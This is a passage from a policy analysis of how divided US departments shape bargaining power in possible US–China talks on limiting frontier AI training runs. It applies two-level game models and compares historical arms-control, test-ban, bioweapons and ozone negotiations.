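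At that probability, Washington gains nothing from the secret. When one department is enough, it gets 10^26.5, the same as if China knew. When it needs two, it misses out on the better ceiling it would have gotten if China knew. China also loses, because it averages 0.7 instead of the 0.85 it would have averaged with full knowledge.

But if China thinks the probability is only 0.4, it makes the safer offer of 10^27, and a president who needed only one department gets more than he would have if China had known this. So an unknown position can help a government whose rivals overestimate its domestic opposition, but it hurts when they expect the president to override that opposition. The second case looks closer to the present one, since some of Beijing's observers describe Trump as the man who can restrain his cabinet.

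Washington can't easily remove the doubt by telling China that a deal needs two departments' agreement, because a president who needed only one would say the same to get the higher ceiling. China would need evidence that a bluffing president couldn't easily produce, such as a statute. And if the president hasn't decided whether he would overrule Commerce, even an honest delegation couldn't tell China whether Commerce's agreement is needed.

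The example makes two assumptions that may not hold in real talks. The first is that China can make only one offer. A real government might return with a better one after a refusal, so some of the failures would become delays. The second is that every American department wants the ceiling as high as possible. An official who feared that very large training runs were dangerous might prefer 10^26.5 to 10^27, and Commerce's veto would then leave him with worse terms. Putnam's examples of tied hands mostly concern things that everyone at home wants more of, such as a larger share of scarce oil, but it is less obvious that everyone in Washington should want a weaker limit on AI.

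### When the delegation is also in doubt

Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, put Putnam's idea into a formal model and found that the effect of a domestic constraint depends heavily on who is uncertain about it. When only the foreign side is uncertain, the constraint may or may not improve the terms, but it doesn't endanger ratification. In the example, only China is uncertain, so the American delegates, who need Commerce's approval, refuse 10^26.5 during the negotiations, and nobody signs an agreement that later collapses.

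Ratification can fail when negotiators are unsure about their own side. These negotiators may still do better on average than negotiators with no constraint, because the deals that survive can be good enough to make up for those that fail. In the example, the delegation might accept 10^26.5 believing that State's consent was enough, then discover that Commerce would not write the rule. By then the agreement would be signed, and China might already have opened its data centres to inspectors. Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, concludes more generally that incomplete information about what domestic actors want is crucial to explaining why ratification fails.

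*Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) reaches a harsher conclusion about division. In its model, an executive negotiates a trade agreement that a legislature must approve. If no election is due, the executive knows what the legislators want. The further their preferences are from his, the more protectionist the agreement becomes, and he can use their opposition as leverage against the foreign government as long as they aren't too hawkish. A legislature like the Defense Department in the example would leave him without a deal.

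An election makes the executive less sure what legislators will accept. Under that uncertainty, greater division makes ratification more likely to fail, makes the expected agreement more protectionist and reduces the executive's influence over the foreign country. This loss of influence directly contradicts Schelling. A president who doesn't know which departments will carry out an AI agreement has a similar but milder problem, because he can question and replace his secretaries but can't do either with Congress.

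Doubt about whether Washington will deliver also makes a signed promise worth less. In the example, a ceiling of 10^27 is worth 0.5 to China if it is sure to be carried out. If China thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that Washington will carry it out, and treats failure as equivalent to no deal, the ceiling is worth 0.3. To restore the original value, Washington would have to lower the ceiling to about 10^26.7, which Commerce would reject. Putnam adds that a foreign government has reason to exaggerate such doubts, since they justify asking for more.

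A negotiator therefore wants the other side to believe that the proposed deal will pass and that a slightly worse one will not. President Carter managed this before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where the other leaders wanted him to lift controls on American oil prices. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and then explained his political problems at length to the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. Schmidt came away convinced that immediate decontrol was impossible but that decontrol by 1981 was feasible. A senior Commerce official could make the same kind of case about a compute ceiling.

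Without such a messenger, Beijing would probably guess badly. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries. He also cites Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's study of international crises, in which top decision-makers disagreed in half the cases. Governments in those crises only occasionally tried to assess their opponents' internal politics, and they did it poorly.

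### When both governments face opposition

China may also face domestic constraints, which the example ignores. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, models talks in which both negotiators need approval at home. If one faces a high hurdle to approval and the other a low or medium one, the first gets a better deal than if neither needed approval, and the second gets a worse one. Incomplete information can remove or reverse this advantage. In one possible outcome, the two sides take so long to agree that both end up worse off than if neither had been constrained.

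In theory, this favors Washington. Putnam argues that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able to claim that domestic pressure rules out a deal, and outsiders have seen few signs of such pressure in Beijing. But authoritarian governments can also need the consent of others at home. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the constitution, as officials then interpreted it, gave the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. Chinese commanders might have a similar say over rules for military AI. If each government overestimated its own leverage and underestimated the other's domestic constraints, the costly delay Tarar describes would be a real danger.

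A president could also deliberately create a constraint by promising a department a veto. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, finds that whether a negotiator would want to do this depends on what the foreign country knows and how closely the department's wishes match his own. If the foreign country is unsure what the negotiator wants, and the department's wishes are too far from his, he will keep the veto to himself. A president content with a limit of 10^26.5 would gain from giving Commerce a veto that China could see, but he would lose the agreement if he gave one to Defense. Trump's statements about limits on AI have varied, so Beijing is probably unsure what he wants, which gives him less reason to give a veto to a department he disagrees with.

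Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, argues that most of these models underestimate the effect of a domestic veto. They usually cover talks on a single issue and assume that whoever must ratify the deal compares it only with no deal. In his model, the ratifier can reject an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. Having to win the ratifier's approval then helps the negotiator even if the ratifier would prefer any agreement to none, a case in which earlier models found no effect. The main exceptions are talks where the negotiators are very impatient and cannot easily divide what they are bargaining over.

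Humphreys supports the claim that a clear constraint helps, but his model does not fit the present AI talks well. In the model, failing to agree is the worst outcome for everyone, but some American officials seem comfortable with no limit on AI. Humphreys also treats the ratifier's preferences as settled. A department that has not worked out what it wants cannot use a veto strategically, and a president who has not chosen a position cannot cite that veto as a constraint.

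Voters may constrain a leader even when an agreement needs no formal ratification. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) starts from the observation that formal ratification is rare and that leaders care about international agreements because they have to stay in office. *Re-election and Renegotiation* examines talks in which one government may lose an election and its successor would renegotiate from whatever it had signed. The prospect of a new government can make an agreement more likely or prevent it, depending on what the parties and voters want. A less formal AI understanding could avoid Senate ratification and still face this uncertainty.

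In a study of bargaining between military allies, Kim finds that domestic opposition to cooperation on an issue generally strengthens a government's bargaining position, while opposition to its leader has no uniform effect. By this reasoning, a Congress that objected to a compute ceiling might help American negotiators, but one that merely disliked the president might not. Kim studied allies, who expect to keep working together, so the finding may apply less well to rivals such as the United States and China.

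### Divisions that make a deal easier

The tied-hands argument assumes that the people who object at home all want more from the foreign government. That was not true at the 1978 Bonn summit, Putnam's main example. Schmidt agreed to additional fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Japan's prime minister promised new efforts towards 7 per cent growth, and Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority had already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and foreign pressure helped it win an argument it had been losing at home.

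Putnam illustrates the logic with a vote. Suppose that two agreements are possible, A and B. Forty-five per cent of voters want A but prefer no agreement to B, and another 45 per cent want B but prefer no agreement to A. The last 10 per cent prefer B but would accept A. Either agreement would then beat no agreement by 55 to 45. If 90 per cent of voters instead wanted A and rejected B, only A could pass. The divided country can accept either deal, so the foreign government has twice as many chances to find one it likes.

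In the AI talks, one agreement might require a shared test before release, and another might cap training runs. If the US government were divided between them, it could perhaps approve either, so a delegation without firm instructions could offer more than one ordered to accept only tests. But Putnam's argument depends on a majority vote. If every department had a veto, the supporters of each agreement would block the other, and neither could pass. The Principals Committee works by consensus, so this kind of division would help only if the president chose between the agreements.

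Departments can also divide the issues between them instead of arguing over a single one. Putnam cites the Law of the Sea negotiations, in which the Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. When each department writes the position on its own subject, the package is almost certain to be unacceptable to other governments. The same could easily happen with AI if Commerce wrote the terms on chips, Defense wrote the terms on military use, and the intelligence agencies wrote the terms on inspection.

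Humphreys concludes that negotiators benefit when their own side is united on matters where the two governments agree and divided on matters where they disagree. Washington and Beijing both seem to want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists, so a dispute between American departments about that would probably only hinder negotiations. A dispute over a training ceiling might be more useful in bargaining.

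### Tests on real and laboratory negotiators

European Union treaties are a good test of these ideas because governments negotiate them with one another and must then each ratify them at home. In *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, König and Slapin (2004) examined what gave each participant strength at the conference that drafted the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. They considered whether the hawkishness of national parliaments affected their governments' bargaining power, and whether the European Parliament informally influenced the agenda. Every delegation could look up the rules for ratifying the treaty, so the case can't show how an undecided government would fare.

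A domestic veto probably helps a government refuse proposals more than it helps it win concessions. When Washington prefers the status quo, Beijing has to satisfy the most reluctant American department to change it, but that department's reluctance gives Beijing no reason to make changes Washington wants. Because no limit on frontier AI is in place, the Commerce Department's veto should help the United States resist a low ceiling on training runs but do little to persuade Beijing to admit inspectors.

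Outsiders may find it hard to see how a veto affects real talks. A constrained government may get its way by keeping a subject off the agenda, and comparing opening offers with final terms would not reveal that influence. If Washington and Beijing never discuss a ceiling on chip holdings, an American department's objection could be the reason, even if nobody ever used a veto.

Laboratory experiments can isolate conflict within a negotiating team more cleanly. In *Team Negotiation*, Nir Halevy had 80 teams of four people negotiate and gave subgroups within some teams conflicting interests. Teams with internal conflict performed worse, which supports the common-sense view that infighting hurts, at least when the people quarreling are on the same negotiating team.

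The harm seems to come from the conflicting interests rather than from having several negotiators. Two earlier experiments by Leigh Thompson and colleagues, in an article also called *Team negotiation*, compared teams with individuals. When at least one side was a team, the two sides exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and earned more in total. But the teams gained no advantage over individual opponents. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* describes experiments with a property sale in which both parties were better off walking away. Teams of two or three were significantly more likely than individuals to walk away.

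Laboratory teams don't answer to a Congress, so Halevy's result is weak evidence about whether a statute would improve Washington's terms. It is more relevant to choosing the delegation. A Commerce official in the talks could show the Chinese what his department would refuse, as Byrd did for Carter, but he could also bring the department's quarrel with the Treasury into the negotiating team. Washington could avoid some of this conflict by having Commerce and the Treasury agree on Commerce's minimum terms before the talks, then having Commerce send someone to explain them.

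### What it costs to win over hawks

A president who needs the consent of hawks, who are suspicious of agreements with a rival, may have to offer them something in return. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) examines such bargains in American arms control, using a formal model and historical evidence. It starts from the saying that "it takes a Nixon to go to China", meaning that a leader with a hawkish reputation can make peace more easily than a dove. Kreps and colleagues note that the record is mixed, with some studies finding that leaders act against their reputations and others that they mostly act in line with them. Hawks who made peace all the time would also lose their reputation as hawks.

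The saying makes sense because a president's support is evidence about whether an agreement is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proposed AI agreements are safe for the United States and half are dangerous. If a hawkish president backs 80 per cent of the safe ones and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, an agreement he supports has an 89 per cent chance of being safe. If a dovish president backs all the safe ones and 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, the chance is only 56 per cent. A dove therefore has more trouble persuading a doubtful senator, even when the agreement is good.

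*The Ratification Premium* mainly argues that a dovish president can close this credibility gap by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators. If they are known to be sceptical of arms control, their support gives others more information than his does. Such legislators may want something in return, so Kreps and colleagues solve their model with and without side payments, which are benefits outside the agreement itself, such as money for a weapons programme.

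In the compute example, the president might offer Defense a larger budget for protecting American data centres if it would accept a lower ceiling. If this brought the department's minimum down from 10^27.8 to 10^27.4, a deal would become possible even with all three departments holding a veto. China would then offer 10^27.4, which is worth only 0.1 to it, compared with the 0.5 it gets when the president needs two departments. Washington would have paid for a much weaker limit, and China would have little reason to accept inspections in return.

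In the actual talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent might have some of a hawk's credibility, because his support for an agreement with China would carry more weight than support from an official who had wanted to sell China more chips. But a cap on training runs might threaten the American lead he wants to protect. A senator who trusted him on export controls would also still want to hear from the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies whether China could hide a large training run.

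The more the president needs a department's support, the more the department could demand in return. A department that knows its consent is essential can ask for nearly everything the agreement is worth to him, while one he could overrule has to settle for less. If he hasn't decided whether he would overrule it, both Beijing and his own officials have to guess, and the department has reason to hold out for more.

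## What happened in earlier talks when Washington had not made up its mind?

American presidents have often sent negotiators abroad before their departments agreed on what to offer. Six such episodes, five over weapons and one over the ozone layer, left enough records to compare. None involved AI or anything much like a limit on computing power, so they are only analogies for AI talks. But the archives and memoirs show things that a bargaining model has to assume, such as what each side told the other and how a foreign government used the time while Washington argued.

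### A private channel, 1971

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. Moscow wanted to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, and leave offensive missiles for later. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, insisted on limiting both together because the Soviet Union was adding long-range missiles quickly while the American total stood still. *Nixon and Arms Control*, an essay by Garrity and Mahan based on Nixon's secret tapes, reports that some American officials preferred to limit ABM systems first, as Moscow did, because they expected strict limits on defences to remove the pressure to build more missiles.

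Nixon knew what he wanted but didn't trust the departments to hold out for it. On 9 January 1971, at the Soviet embassy, Kissinger offered the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, an ABM agreement coupled with a freeze on new land-based missiles. Secretary of State William Rogers, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the formal talks, did not know this channel existed. Dobrynin reported agreement in principle within about a month. He then spent much of the spring in Moscow, where a party congress occupied the leadership, and Kissinger waited until late April for a firm acceptance.

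The Soviet government was now dealing with two American negotiators, and Smith did not know about Kissinger's proposal. In early May Smith's Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, described to him a plan very close to Kissinger's. Smith took it for a new Soviet offer and reported it to Washington. *Editorial Note*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, reproduces the telephone call in which Kissinger complained to Dobrynin on 11 May. Kissinger could not tell his colleagues that Semenov had misstated the Soviet position, because none of them knew he had been discussing it with Dobrynin. Unless he and Dobrynin resolved the matter, he said, Washington would have to send Semenov a formal answer and there would be "total confusion".

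Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make such an offer and that the Soviet delegation knew nothing of the private talks. Michael Krepon, who reviewed the declassified record in Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012), thinks that Soviet negotiators did know and periodically tried to take advantage of it. The transcript alone can't show who is right. Even if the mix-up was innocent, it gave Moscow a chance to learn whether Smith would settle for less than Kissinger would.

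Secrecy also affected the wording. Kissinger wanted the Soviet letter to make clear that the two sides would conclude both agreements at the same time. Dobrynin warned him that going back to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner council, would take two more weeks. Kissinger settled for oral assurances and wrote down his own understanding.

Kissinger told Smith about all this over breakfast on 19 May, the day before Nixon was to announce the deal on television. According to Smith's own record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he objected that the drafting was imprecise. Kissinger promised to try to fix one phrase but said he had no flexibility for further changes. Smith replied that he could take no responsibility for the text. Rogers learned of the deal from Nixon the same morning, and complained afterwards that he had to be informed even if he didn't need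 to be involved.

The announcement said that the two governments would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons "together with" an ABM agreement. Within days the Soviet delegation argued that this meant negotiating the whole ABM agreement before the freeze on offensive weapons. When formal talks resumed in July, the governments also disagreed about when the freeze would start, how far it allowed them to modernise their missiles, and whether it covered missiles on submarines. Garrity and Mahan conclude that the talks stalled because the two sides disagreed about what they had settled in the back channel. The two governments needed almost another year, and more private talks between Kissinger and Dobrynin, before Nixon could sign the agreements in May 1972.

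A back channel also makes it easy to misdescribe opposition at home, as the argument over submarines shows. A second *Memorandum of Conversation* in the Office of the Historian's series records Kissinger telling Dobrynin that many American officials were not eager to limit submarine missiles and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not be unhappy if Moscow refused. Yet on 31 March 1972 he told Nixon that he would rather leave the submarines out but couldn't see how to go against the Chiefs. The Chiefs may have changed their minds in between, but Dobrynin had no way to check, because the people who could have corrected Kissinger were not in the room. A foreign government that knows this can happen has good reason to discount whatever the envoy says about opposition at home.

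At the Moscow summit, Kissinger settled the last terms himself while Smith's delegation waited in Helsinki. The two men quarrelled by cable over old Soviet diesel submarines. Kissinger later wrote, as quoted by the Office of the Historian, that Smith had first accepted his formula and then called it a "free ride" for the Soviets. The editor of the Office's volume of official documents writes in the introduction that such exchanges were often "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding".

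Nixon and Kissinger maintained that the normal process could never have produced these agreements. Krepon, writing on Arms Control Wonk, calls the agreements historic but argues that the subterfuge did not bring better terms and fed a backlash against SALT two years after Congress had supported it almost unanimously. Smith argued that the Soviets had wanted some link between offensive and defensive limits from the start, so Kissinger had won less than he claimed. It is hard to tell whether the formal talks would have reached the same deal. By May Semenov was offering Smith much the same thing, but he may have done so only because Kissinger had already proposed it to Moscow.

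### Kissinger in Moscow, January 1976

Five years later the departments knew all about the talks, and the trouble came from inside the official process. President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 to limit each country to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. They had not settled what to do about the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that American intelligence thought could fly much further than Moscow admitted, or the cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft in which the United States was several years ahead.

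Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, was due to see Brezhnev on Wednesday 21 January. On the Monday, Ford met with the National Security Council to make sure, as he put it, that there was no uncertainty about the American position. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* show that much was still open. Under Ford's plan, Kissinger would first propose counting new Backfires within the 2,400 limit and every ship armed with longer-range cruise missiles within the 1,320 limit. If Brezhnev refused, Kissinger would cable home, and Ford would probably let him propose separate limits on Backfires and on the ships.

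Nobody had settled the numbers for that second offer. The officials discussed 300 or 400 Backfires, 50 ships, 15 missile launchers on each ship, and whether one bomber was worth one missile or two. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he did not know what the right ratio was. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller wanted to reopen the limit on land-based cruise missiles, which the American delegation had already accepted in Geneva. Kissinger said they were in a "never-never land", because no one had any idea what ship-based missile programme the United States would have.

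Before leaving for Moscow, Kissinger told the others, "I will not be the fall guy for this group." He needed figures because Brezhnev would have to take any offer to the Politburo and could not promise to find out the American number later. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, answered that a bad position would do more damage than a delay. Ford agreed that Kissinger must have some flexibility and said that no agreement would be the worst outcome. He also asked for military estimates comparing the first and second offers that Kissinger would take to Moscow.

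Brezhnev responded to the opening offer by accepting limits on cruise missiles carried by bombers, proposing to ban longer-range ones from ships and from land, and refusing to count the Backfire as a strategic weapon. Kissinger cabled that he would explore a five-year deal of about 250 Backfires against about 25 ships. Ford's National Security Council met to consider the idea at 5:30 that afternoon in Washington. Brezhnev had proposed to resume at 5 p.m. in Moscow, which was 9 a.m. in Washington, so the council met hours after Kissinger expected to need its opinion.

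Admiral James Holloway, standing in for Brown, told that meeting that the Navy had no programme to put long-range cruise missiles on surface ships, according to the minutes filed with *Talking Points for Today's NSC Meeting on SALT* (Scowcroft, 1976). He said it could have six suitable ships by 1982, or perhaps 10 to 15 if the government gave the work the highest priority. Yet the Pentagon itself had proposed the opening offer, which counted such ships against the American total. "I am dumbfounded by what you are saying today," Ford told him. Holloway explained that the Navy didn't think much of missiles on surface ships and had hoped that counting them would help to kill the idea.

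President Ford's envoy was using a version of a negotiating position when Ford learned that the Navy had supported it for reasons of its own. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, then attacked the new trade as well, saying that ten bombers for one ship was the reverse of what it should be and would be next to impossible to defend. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, reminded everyone that they had a negotiation under way and could not put off the question. Ford ended by asking the Navy for another study, on whether submarines could help offset the Backfires.

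Members of Kissinger's delegation in Moscow wrote, in a message published by the Office of the Historian, that progress needed "absolute, unqualified support from Washington". Without it, the delegation would have to propose putting off the issues of the Backfire bomber and sea-based missiles, a step it thought worse for the United States than any offer so far. The writers added that they were venting "a real outrage" for the first time in their careers.

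Kissinger made a second offer, with a ceiling of 275 Backfires and 25 ships for five years and a cut in the overall total to 2,300. Brezhnev rejected it, but he too was willing to go down to 2,300 or lower if Washington would ban the longer-range missiles from ships and land. By 11 February American officials were weighing replies, including two that were tougher than what Kissinger had already offered. A briefing paper in Scowcroft (1976), *NSC Meeting, 2/11/76*, warned that Brezhnev could only conclude from these that Washington was stonewalling. Kissinger blamed Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense. Telephone transcripts that Burr (2014) published in *Kissinger to Ford* show him urging the president to tell Rumsfeld to "get with it" on SALT. Ford left office without an agreement, and Jimmy Carter signed SALT II only in June 1979.

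A united government might also have failed. Brezhnev refused every numerical limit on the Backfire that Kissinger offered, and official Soviet estimates of its range supported his position. Still, the dispute in Washington did harm that Brezhnev's refusal doesn't explain. Kissinger liked the offer to limit ships because the United States would give up nothing, and the Pentagon disliked it because the ships were worth so little compared with the bombers. They could have had that argument before he left. American negotiators could face a similar problem over AI if they offered to limit training runs above a certain size before any department had found out whether American companies planned runs that large.

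### A negotiator without instructions, 1982

Paul Nitze went further than Kissinger, because he acted without the president's backing. He led the American delegation at talks in Geneva on medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, and NATO planned to respond in late 1983 by deploying American cruise missiles and the much faster Pershing II. Washington's official position was the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if Moscow scrapped all its medium-range missiles. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, had championed this proposal over the objections of State Department officials, who thought Moscow would not agree to it. Reagan adopted it in November 1981, but the departments still disagreed about whether to accept anything less.

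On 16 July 1982 Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, took a walk in the Jura mountains and worked out a package. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The United States would use its launchers only for the slower cruise missiles and would keep the Pershing II out of Europe. The Soviet Union would freeze the number of its SS-20s in Asia. Nitze had no authority to offer any of this. His memoir, *From Hiroshima to Glasnost* (1989), and Strobe Talbott's history of the talks, *Deadly Gambits* (1984), describe the package as a joint exploration that the two men would take to their capitals and that either government could disown.

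Both governments rejected the package that Nitze and Kvitsinsky had discussed privately. Perle and his superior, Caspar Weinberger, opposed it in Washington. Reagan did not see why the United States should give up its fast missile while the Soviet Union kept its own. When Nitze wondered how to explain this to the Soviets, Reagan suggested telling them that he worked for "one tough son of a bitch". Kvitsinsky returned to Geneva in late September with Moscow's rejection and no interest in further private exchanges. NATO began its deployment in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. The two countries got rid of these missiles only after the talks of 1986–87.

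Moscow's answer would have ended the deal even if the Pentagon had supported it. Kvitsinsky may have had no more backing than Nitze. The Soviet government may also have seen little reason to make concessions to stop the Pershing II while public protest in Western Europe might stop it anyway. Nitze's walk did make Reagan rule on a specific alternative to the zero option, which nobody had asked him to do before, and he turned it down.

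### How small a nuclear test?

The Clinton administration argued for two years about how large an explosion a comprehensive test ban should allow. In July 1993 Clinton extended a pause in American testing, and treaty talks began in Geneva in January 1994. The weapons laboratories and the Defense Department wanted to keep very small tests to check that ageing warheads still worked. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, wanted tighter limits or no such tests at all. For much of the talks, the American position allowed experiments with a nuclear yield of up to about four pounds of TNT. In mid-1995 the Pentagon pressed for a limit as high as 500 tons of TNT.

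The delegation therefore could not tell other governments what the treaty would ban. The other nuclear powers wanted their own allowances, at different levels, and an American exception gave them an excuse to keep asking. States without nuclear weapons wanted no exceptions. Everyone could keep drafting the parts about monitoring stations and inspections, but not the ban itself.

A technical study published in August 1995, *Nuclear Testing*, narrowed the dispute. It came from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, and experienced warhead designers from the laboratories took part. A modern warhead uses a little fusion fuel to "boost" its first stage, and JASON found that tests too small to start boosting were of limited value to the United States. This undercut the compromise officials had been arguing over, since designers would learn little from a test of a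 few pounds, and a test large enough to teach them much would hardly be compatible with a ban.

On 11 August 1995, Clinton chose a zero-yield limit for the nuclear test ban treaty. He also promised the weapons laboratories a large programme of computer simulation and other experiments to replace testing, and said he would consider withdrawing from the treaty if he could no longer certify a vital type of warhead. France, under heavy criticism for resuming its own tests, had backed a zero limit the day before, and Britain and Russia followed. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996.

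The decision settled the American position, but the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour when it needed 67, and it has never entered into force. Clinton had won over the departments with promises of funding, but the same promises did not persuade enough senators. The opposing party had gained control of the Senate after the talks began. The treaty bans any nuclear explosion without defining one, and American officials have since accused Russia of conducting low-yield tests.

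### Inspections for biological weapons

The same president also let his agencies go on disagreeing about inspections for germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but provides no inspections. From January 1995 its members negotiated a protocol in Geneva that would have made them declare certain laboratories and factories and admit visitors. American drug companies feared for their trade secrets, and the Commerce Department supported them. The Defense Department worried about exposing its research on defences against germ weapons. Arms control officials wanted stronger inspections, though some of them doubted that any inspector could tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant.

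Clinton endorsed an inspection system in his State of the Union address in January 1998, and his administration published a position that month. It favoured investigating suspected violations but resisted routine visits to declared sites. The White House did not make the departments agree on the rest of the position, and the delegation often had little to propose. European governments, several of which wanted stronger inspections, kept negotiating. China and Iran, among others, sought weaker inspections or an end to Western export controls on biological equipment.

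In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, put forward a complete compromise text. He had tried to meet several American objections without knowing whether any version would satisfy Washington. George W. Bush's new government reviewed the text, and on 25 July its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the conference that the United States could not support it. He said more drafting would not help because the whole approach was unsound and would put secrets at risk without catching cheats. The other governments decided not to continue without the United States, and the talks ended.

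Bush's election mattered, because a different president might have accepted the text. But the long dispute had left him with no American commitment to break and no department that had staked much on the outcome. Tóth and his colleagues had spent years making concessions to a government that had not said what it would sign.

### Authority first, argument afterwards

Officials in Washington also argued over the ozone talks, but only after the American negotiators had received written instructions. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation for the State Department, recounts the talks in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). In the autumn of 1986, he and his colleagues drafted a request for negotiating authority under the Circular 175 procedure. They proposed freezing CFCs,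 then cutting them in stages by up to 95 per cent, with regular reviews of the science. Other departments and agencies cleared the request, and the State Department approved it in late November, before the first round of talks.

Early in 1987, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, the White House science office and officials from several other agencies began to object to the paper. They complained that only junior staff had cleared it, and they tried to reopen it in the Domestic Policy Council, a Cabinet-level body. The argument became public at the end of May, when newspapers reported that Hodel preferred "personal protection", such as hats and sunglasses, to regulation, and it lasted into June. The Environmental Protection Agency and Secretary of State George Shultz defended the original position. The Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits of controls, mostly from preventing deaths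 by skin cancer, far outweighed the costs. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong agreement.

The European Community was the main opponent abroad, since its companies sold CFCs around the world. It first favoured a cap on production, but by the April round it had moved to a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut. European negotiators could follow the American quarrel in the press, and some had reason to hope Hodel would win. In June, Reagan sided mainly with the delegation. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 the following March.

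The written authority hadn't prevented a fight, but it let Benedick keep negotiating from a cleared position for as long as the argument lasted. To prevail, Hodel had to persuade the president to withdraw a proposal that foreign governments had already seen. Benedick is describing his own success, and he may give the written authority too much credit. American CFC producers had accepted the idea of international limits in September 1986, before he had that authority, partly because they feared stricter rules at home than abroad.

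### What separates the successes from the failures?

| Case | Who disagreed | What settled it | The other side meanwhile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT, 1971 | White House against officials who preferred an ABM deal first | Nixon and Kissinger bypassed the departments | Raised similar terms with the official delegation | Agreements a year later, after disputes over vague terms |
| SALT, January 1976 | Kissinger, the Pentagon and the Navy | Nothing, before Kissinger had to negotiate | Accepted some points, refused limits on the Backfire | No agreement under Ford |
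| Walk in the woods, 1982 | Nitze and the Pentagon | Reagan refused the package | Refused it too | Talks collapsed in 1983 |
| Test ban, 1993–95 | Pentagon and laboratories against the arms control agency and Energy Secretary | A technical study, then Clinton's decision | Sought allowances of their own | Treaty signed, then rejected by the Senate |
| Bioweapons protocol, 1995–2001 | Commerce, Defense and arms control officials | A new administration refused the text | Drafted a compromise without knowing American terms | Talks ended |
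| Ozone, 1986–87 | Interior and White House offices against State and the environment agency | Written authority, then Reagan's decision | The European Community resisted deep cuts | Protocol signed and ratified |

A president's decision comes closest to explaining the pattern. In the three talks that ended in agreements, Nixon, Clinton and Reagan had each approved the main terms before the American side announced or signed anything. But presidents also decided against a deal, as Reagan did in 1982 and Bush in 2001. A decision settles the American position, and whether a deal follows depends on what the president chose and what the other side wants.

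The president's decision also has to cover the terms. Ford repeatedly told his advisers that having no agreement would be the worst result, but that did not settle how many Backfire bombers Kissinger could offer. Clinton's call for inspections in 1998 did not specify which factories the inspectors could visit. President Trump's remark in November that he and Xi both want AI regulations also leaves the terms open. An American negotiator could not work out from it whether to accept a ceiling on training runs, or how high it should be.

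Early written authority helped in the ozone talks, but the test ban talks got as far as a signed treaty without it. Clinton's delegation had proposed allowing small tests and later withdrew the proposal. Ford's plan of 19 January 1976 was also a kind of authority, agreed with the department heads present, and it collapsed in two days. The difference may be how much work came first. Benedick's paper set out the stages of the cuts and the agencies had studied it for weeks, whereas Ford's advisers approved a sequence of offers with the figures missing. A cleared paper on AI that said only "seek a limit on frontier training" would probably protect a delegation no better than Ford's plan did.

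Technical studies were of limited help in settling Washington's position. JASON's report worked because officials disagreed about a factual question, how much a designer could learn from a very small explosion, and because the Pentagon and the laboratories trusted the people who answered it. Clinton still had to buy the laboratories' support. In the bioweapons talks, several countries ran trial inspections, but the results could not settle how much commercial risk was worth taking for a modest chance of catching a cheat. In 1976 the Navy's accurate figures on its ships came out too late and made things worse, because they destroyed a position that its own department had proposed. For AI, a respected panel might settle whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run of a given size, but not whether American companies ought to stop at that size.

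Kissinger and Nitze each acted alone. Kissinger, who had the president's approval before he approached the Soviets, got an agreement. Nitze sought approval afterwards and failed. That suggests a back channel is useful for finding out quickly whether a deal is possible, provided the envoy really speaks for the leader. It is a poor way to draft the deal, because it shuts out the people who know the details. Smith saw over a single breakfast that the 1971 text was loosely worded. An envoy who privately agreed a compute ceiling with Beijing could likewise leave it unclear when the ceiling took effect, whether it covered rented chips, and whether developers could finish training runs already under way. The Commerce Department would find those gaps, but perhaps only after the deal was announced.

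Six cases are too few to rank these explanations with any confidence, and they are not a fair sample. They are included partly because tapes, minutes or books about them exist. There may be no record of cases where a divided government never made a proposal, and division could have done the most harm in those cases. Participants wrote much of the surviving record, and they tend to blame their rivals at home or the other side.

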